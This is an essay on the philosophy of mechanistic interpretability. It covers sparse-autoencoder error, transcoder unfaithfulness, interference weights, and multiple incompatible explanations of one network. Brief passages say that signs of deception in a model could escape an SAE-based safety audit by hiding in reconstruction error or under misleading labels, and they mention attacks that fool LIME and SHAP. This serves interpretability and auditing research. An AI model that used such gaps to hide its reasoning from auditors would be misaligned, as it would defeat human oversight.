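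Galilean idealization, as Weisberg defines it, also requires a complete representation as its goal, and it is unclear what that would be for sparse-autoencoder features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that researchers who considered their dictionary orders of magnitude short of a "complete" set of features did not precisely define a complete set. Without a precise definition, nobody can say which of two dictionaries is closer to complete.

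Zero error can't be the definition, because it is too easy to achieve. Without the sparsity penalty, an SAE with a large dictionary can learn to copy its input. With enough directions, it could assign one to every example in its training data. A researcher can also add the error e back to the reconstruction, which restores the original activation x exactly. All three methods remove the error without making the activations easier to understand. Sparsity therefore has to be justified by how it helps people understand the network. It is not a Galilean distortion, since it doesn't make the calculation easier and nobody wants to remove it later.

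Knuuttila and Morgan's work on economics suggests why restoring what a model left out is rarely simple. The omitted factors may depend on the ones already in the model, so adding them changes the rest. Factors that are each small enough to neglect may also matter together, which is a real possibility for an error that could contain thousands of faint features. Sometimes the modeller has to reformulate the model instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) attempts this. It lists several problems with SAEs besides their error, including whether sparsity is a good proxy for interpretability, and then decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations. The components must add up to the original weights, with as few as possible used on any one input.

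Luo and Chua agree with Knuuttila and Morgan that scientists cannot return to the full representation, but they still want scientists to check their idealizations. They think scientists can trust a model when it is close enough to something more realistic in the respects that matter for its use. The ideal gas law passes this test at low pressure and high temperature, where the more realistic van der Waals equation gives nearly the same results. An SAE's user could similarly aim to state how large the error is and on which inputs it stays small enough to ignore.

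### Does the error make a difference?

A minimalist could accept a permanent error as long as it made no difference to the behaviour in question. Researchers can test whether the error matters by removing it. They replace x with the SAE's reconstruction of x, run the rest of the network, and compare the network's loss with and without the replacement. For a language model, the loss on one token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

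A common score is the share of the loss that the SAE recovers, compared with setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with the activations zeroed is 12. The score is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98%. Zeroing the activations damages the network so badly that almost anything would score well against it. With a less damaging baseline that had a loss of 4, the same SAE would score 90%.

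A rise of 0.2 nats may also matter a great deal. If it is spread evenly, the network gives each correct token about 18% less probability. But it could also come entirely from one token in fifty, with a rise of 10 nats on each, which would cut the probability of the correct token there by a factor of about 22,000. If those tokens were the answers to arithmetic problems, the error would contain most of what a person needed to explain the network's arithmetic.

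The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general principle that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. A minimalist must therefore name the behaviour first, then remove the error on examples of that behaviour. An average over all kinds of text cannot replace that test.

A minimalist model still has to be tested against measurements. Luo and Chua recall that physicists long dismissed the Ising model, Weisberg's own example, as irrelevant to real magnets. They began to take it seriously in the 1960s, partly because of an exponent that describes how a fluid's pressure varies with its volume at the critical temperature. Experiments gave about 4.2, the older theories predicted 3, and the Ising model predicted 5.2. The Ising model's error was still large, but it was smaller than that of the older theories, and later refinements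 brought prediction and measurement closer together.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network. To follow the computation from one point to the next, researchers use a transcoder, which takes a layer's input and predicts its output through a sparse set of features. A network with transcoders in place of its original layers is a replacement model. Researchers can trace how its features affect one another on a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

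Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that this change of purpose brought a new risk. Features that only describe what the activations contain may be inconvenient, but they won't mislead anyone about the computation. A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately and still compute it differently, just as two programs can add the numbers from 1 to n by different methods.

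Olah's example is a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, which it computes as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these two parts. Olah then repeats one data point, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it makes up 5% of the data. The transcoder learns an additional feature that activates on this point and produces the whole output at once, even though the network processes this point the same way as any other. The sparsity penalty encourages the additional feature because one active feature adds a smaller penalty than three.

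In a simplified version, suppose the memorized feature has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that strength to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the network outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature on its own gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The second and third outputs are wrong because the feature makes each output depend on all three inputs, while each output of the network depends on only one.

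This is a serious problem for a minimalist reading, because the error can be close to zero while the model contains the wrong difference-makers. Changing the inputs slightly would reveal this mistake, but removing the error would not. Olah therefore added a penalty for mismatches in how the outputs respond to small input changes. This removed the memorized feature, though some of the other features stayed slightly distorted. Superposition probably blurs these responses in real networks, so Olah doesn't recommend matching them perfectly.

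Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary. It establishes that transcoders can be unfaithful to a network's internal computation, but not how often they are in practice. Transcoders have less freedom than a surrogate such as LIME, because a transcoder has to match the network after every layer it replaces, not just at the end.

### Interference weights

Even with perfect features, the connections between them would still pose a problem. In the pentagon network, each feature should affect only itself, so ideally its connection to itself would be 1 and its connections to the others would be 0. The actual connections include 0.31 and −0.81, because five directions can't fit into two dimensions without overlapping. Olah and colleagues call such by-products interference weights. These weights are real, but they don't help the network do its task and may harm it. Attribution graphs, which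 cover one prompt at a time, were developed largely to avoid them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights, trained on ordinary text and code. They calculated about 331 million direct connections among its tokens, positions, transcoder features and predictions. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model should predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, but other parts of the model outweigh it.

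Turner and colleagues measured a connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. They then deleted connections, starting with the least effective. Deleting 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. This is close to Strevens's procedure carried out on a real network, and it supports the minimalist idea that most of the detail can be left out.

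What remains is still very complex. Nearly half of the connections that Turner and colleagues sampled were helpful on average, which implies more helpful connections than the original model has weights. They suspect that a different set of units would allow a sparser description.

The two measures are also useful for different questions. Someone explaining how the model predicts text well can leave out connections that harm its predictions, even though removing them would make the outputs less faithful to the original model's. Someone explaining the model's mistakes might need those connections. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore these weights, but they add that this claim needs serious scrutiny.

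### Are features the network's own units?

A minimalist explanation in terms of features assumes that features are causes inside the network, not just a convenient way to describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a strong form of this view. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that there is therefore a fact about how well an explanation fits a network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that a model's understanding of concepts consists of features.

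Experiments give this view some support. When Anthropic's researchers amplified features for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their Claude models, the model kept mentioning the bridge. In the small model that Turner and colleagues studied, a feature for Chinese text has its largest connections to the pieces that make up Chinese characters, and these connections help the model's predictions.

Such cases show that some features affect behaviour. The strong feature hypothesis is the much broader claim that a network's whole computation consists of such features, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own, so that a long enough catalogue of them would describe the network completely. There are several reasons to doubt this.

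A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can grow without getting any closer to how the network works. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes as six directions and combines them. A large dictionary might instead list nine coloured shapes, with a separate entry for "red circle". Its reconstruction error could be small, but it would miss that the network stores colour and shape separately.

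Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning in terms of inputs. A counter of how many times a program has repeated a step is essential to the program, but the texts that activate it might look unrelated. A system can also behave as if it followed a rule that it doesn't store anywhere. If a chess program prefers a move after a long search, the reason lies in the whole search, so no single direction represents it.

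The short labels can mislead even when a feature is real. The coffee paper takes its title from a feature labelled "coffee" that also activates on coffins. A label can also be accurate about when a feature activates and still suggest the wrong mechanism. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that activates strongly only on line breaks, mostly in repetitive computer code. Its connection from the line-break token is weak, although a reader would expect a strong positive one. The feature gets its main signal from earlier tokens in the code, and negative connections from other kinds of blank space stop it from activating on them.

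*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) compares counting and sorting features to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. Researchers often define features as the basic units of the algorithm a network carries out, but *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* objects that there may be no unique, clean algorithm.

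These objections do not rule out a minimalist explanation of a particular behaviour. Such an explanation requires only that the difference-makers for that behaviour are features, which experiments can check. It can be correct even if other parts of the network are not features. The objections do count heavily against the plan to list all of a network's features and check that each is safe.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs can be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Discovery requires less accuracy from the idealization, because a researcher can test a suggested feature by other means and loses only an opportunity if the SAE misses one. A safety auditor who searches a dictionary for signs of deception and finds none is in a weaker position, because the relevant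 activity could be in the error, under a misleading label, or spread across a computation that no single direction represents.

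## Several incompatible explanations of one network

A safety auditor who doubts one sparse autoencoder can train a second on the same network, and the second dictionary will probably contain many features that the first lacks. This disagreement may be acceptable under Weisberg's third kind of idealization, in which scientists use several incompatible models without expecting a single best one, but only if there is a reason why one model wouldn't be enough. Weisberg's main reason is a trade-off between aims such as accuracy, generality and simplicity.

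Chemists, for instance, use two incompatible accounts of bonding. Valence bond theory, in which a pair of electrons belongs to two neighbouring atoms, is convenient for working out which atoms hold together. Chemists use molecular orbital theory, in which electrons spread over the whole molecule, to work out how the molecule absorbs light.

Underdetermination differs from a trade-off between models because the rival explanations serve the same aim equally well and the evidence doesn't favor one over another. For example, two curves may pass through every measured point and differ only in the gaps. Choosing between them mainly requires more measurements, whereas a researcher facing a trade-off can use each model for what it does best. Apart from one proposal by Sullivan, nobody seems to have asked in print which sets of explanations of a network count as multiple-models idealization, so the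 other judgments below come directly from Weisberg's definition.

### 45,543 explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict. They accept that explanations often differ without conflicting, because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways, so they kept the question and the way of simplifying the same.

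They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with everything outside it deleted, and kept the 85 that got every validation example right. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

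Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. One way to compute XOR is to check that a or b is present and that they are not both present. Another is to check for a without b, or b without a. They tried to match the intermediate steps of each algorithm to groups of neurons. To test a match, they copied the activations of those neurons from a run on one input into a run on another. The network's output had to change exactly as the algorithm's output would if the corresponding value were swapped. They tested only these two of the 56 algorithms they had listed and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

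As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

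The conflict is somewhat less severe than it looks from the numbers, because several circuits in the same network can each be able to compute XOR alone. The explanations conflict only when someone claims that the network computes XOR through one particular circuit. Still, this is underdetermination, not multiple-models idealization, because the explanations share one aim and meet the same criteria perfectly. Some circuits are smaller than others, but a smaller circuit that is equally accurate gives nothing up, so there is no trade-off.

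Méloux and colleagues concede that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

### Different seeds and different sizes

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its two features' directions were within about 46 degrees of each other, both in the weights that detect the feature and in the weights that write it back into the reconstruction.

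Two SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%.

Perhaps the network has a huge stock of real features and each SAE finds a different sample. The dictionaries would then be incomplete but compatible. Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which fits this explanation. But if repeated runs could find the whole stock, nearly every feature should eventually turn up more than once. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in no other, and this share seemed to be levelling off above zero as they added more SAEs.

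This looks like underdetermination too. The SAEs had different seeds but the same data, size and loss, so their differences don't reflect different aims. Overlap did vary with design. SAEs that penalize feature strength overlapped more than those that keep only the k largest strengths, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the penalty had found over 90% overlap. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, so making them bigger is unlikely to make different seeds yield the same features.

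Changing the size of the dictionary has a more mixed effect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some additions reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others increased it, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information with different features.

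Leask and colleagues trained further SAEs on the feature directions to see how the dictionaries overlapped. These SAEs decomposed a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A dictionary with an Einstein feature can describe a mention of him with that one feature, while a smaller dictionary needs several. However, the dictionary with the Einstein feature is longer, and using a single feature for him hides what he has in common with other scientists.

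That is a trade-off between two kinds of simplicity. A researcher who keeps both dictionaries for this reason is using multiple-models idealization, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task. But the smaller dictionary also misses some information altogether, which is an ordinary shortcoming and a reason to want a better dictionary.

### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together

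Sullivan proposes multiple-models idealization as a remedy for the failures of LIME and SHAP. If neither method can isolate the difference-makers on its own, researchers could use both, together with counterfactual explanations, and hold each to a less demanding rule. Different explanations could serve different purposes. A set of methods might also be harder to fool, since the attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work against SHAP.

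The OR classifier from the discussion of surrogates, which outputs 1 if a or b is present, shows how each method would do a different part of the work. In this example, both a and b are present.

- LIME, with the weighting used earlier, gives a and b coefficients of 0.25 each.
- SHAP gives them 0.125 each.
- A counterfactual explanation removes both.

These results are compatible, despite appearances, because they describe different things. LIME's coefficients describe the network's behavior on nearby copies of the case, SHAP's shares add up to the 0.25 by which this output exceeds the average, and the counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that turns the output from 1 to 0.

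The methods have different aims, unlike two runs that differ only in their random seed. It is less clear whether these aims compete. For the classifier, a table of its four possible cases is perfectly accurate and answers all three questions. A trade-off between the aims appears only when a network is too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

Sullivan cautions that there is no rule for combining the explanations when they conflict, and that finding one would take considerable work. In the OR example, the average of 0.25 and 0.125 would not be the answer to either question. She also cites research suggesting that several explanations at once can confuse and overload people. Her proposal may therefore be useful only to engineers who audit models, and not to the rejected loan applicant.

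### Independent lies

Levins trusted a result more when models with different simplifications agreed on it. He wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The models he had in mind shared a core biological assumption, and he took their agreement as a sign that the result came from that assumption.

The argument depends on the methods' errors being independent. Suppose three methods each mark an irrelevant input as important 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will make this mistake about the same input once in a thousand cases. If the errors come from a false assumption that all three share, they could agree on the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the second and third methods would add no evidence.

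LIME and SHAP are not fully independent, because both run the network on altered inputs. Sullivan notes that the attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME. Counterfactual methods do not use a surrogate model, but many ignore how inputs depend on one another. If all three methods indicate that a higher income would have secured a loan, this supports a conclusion about the network but only weakly supports advice to the applicant.

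People can easily miss a shared cause, as a case involving SAEs shows. Balagansky and colleagues had matched features between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in that collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good match probably depended on this. Recurrence across different seeds is a better test of a feature, but those SAEs still share a sparsity penalty. If that penalty favours a combined feature such as "Einstein", it will do so whatever the seed.

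*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same methods to a network with random weights as one check. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

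The paper includes a similar experiment on the language model BERT. Simple classifiers could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance using the activations at any layer, but by the paper's statistical test they did no better than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. If methods agree just as well on a random network, their agreement does not show that they have found anything the network learned in training.

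### Is there one explanation to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalizes well contains a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Their argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. They first apply it to networks, arguing that a network's successful predictions suggest it has captured real structure. They then argue that a researcher's explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it successfully predicts the activations at every layer, including under interventions.

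The 159 perfect matches in the XOR network cast doubt on the second step. Each predicted the effects of the interventions perfectly, yet they can't all describe the one way the network works. A realist could reply that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, under which an explanation must match the activations throughout the network and not only in selected neurons. The realist could add that a network with four basic inputs leaves little to generalize about. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the stricter standard would leave only one explanation.

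Ayonrinde and Jaburi have also developed a list of explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, to help researchers choose among candidates that fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this but argues that such preferences can fail. (It comes from the same French research unit as the XOR study, so it is not independent support for that study's conclusions.) It treats every explanation, including a circuit, as a surrogate fitted for a task, which is a broader use of the word than in the discussion of LIME. To define a task, a researcher specifies which questions about the network the explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error:

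L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task has a unique solution only if a single explanation reaches the minimum.

The paper gives a small example in which this fails. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two neurons, A and B. Its output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only one of the neurons keeps the other at 0 despite any attempt to change it.

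| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network's ordinary outputs. Preferring simpler circuits rules out the one with both neurons but leaves the other two tied. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. Strevens's procedure can't break it either, since it could keep A or B, just as it could keep either input of the OR classifier.

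When the neurons are forced to take particular values, the results match only the circuit that had been rejected as less simple. This is encouraging because anyone with access to a network can run more tests to reduce underdetermination. It is also a warning against choosing the simplest explanation instead of running those tests. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. Until someone finds them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that remain consistent with the evidence.

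There is some evidence that a network's activations can distinguish between algorithms when its outputs can't. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms, four that sort and two that count, for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the networks' activations using a score from 0 to 1. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can indicate that two networks work the same way, but not how they work, so it wouldn't by itself identify the right explanation of the XOR network.

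The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is compatible with realism and requires only that researchers show the evidence singles out one explanation before claiming to have found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person to use depends on that person's purpose and how much precision it requires.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real mechanism. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts.

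This answers the worry about dictionary size well, because a coarse dictionary and a fine one can describe the same network at different levels. It helps less with random seeds, because two dictionaries that differ only in their seeds describe the network at the same level and for the same purpose. If they support prediction and intervention equally well, the standard that Williams and colleagues propose gives no reason to prefer either.
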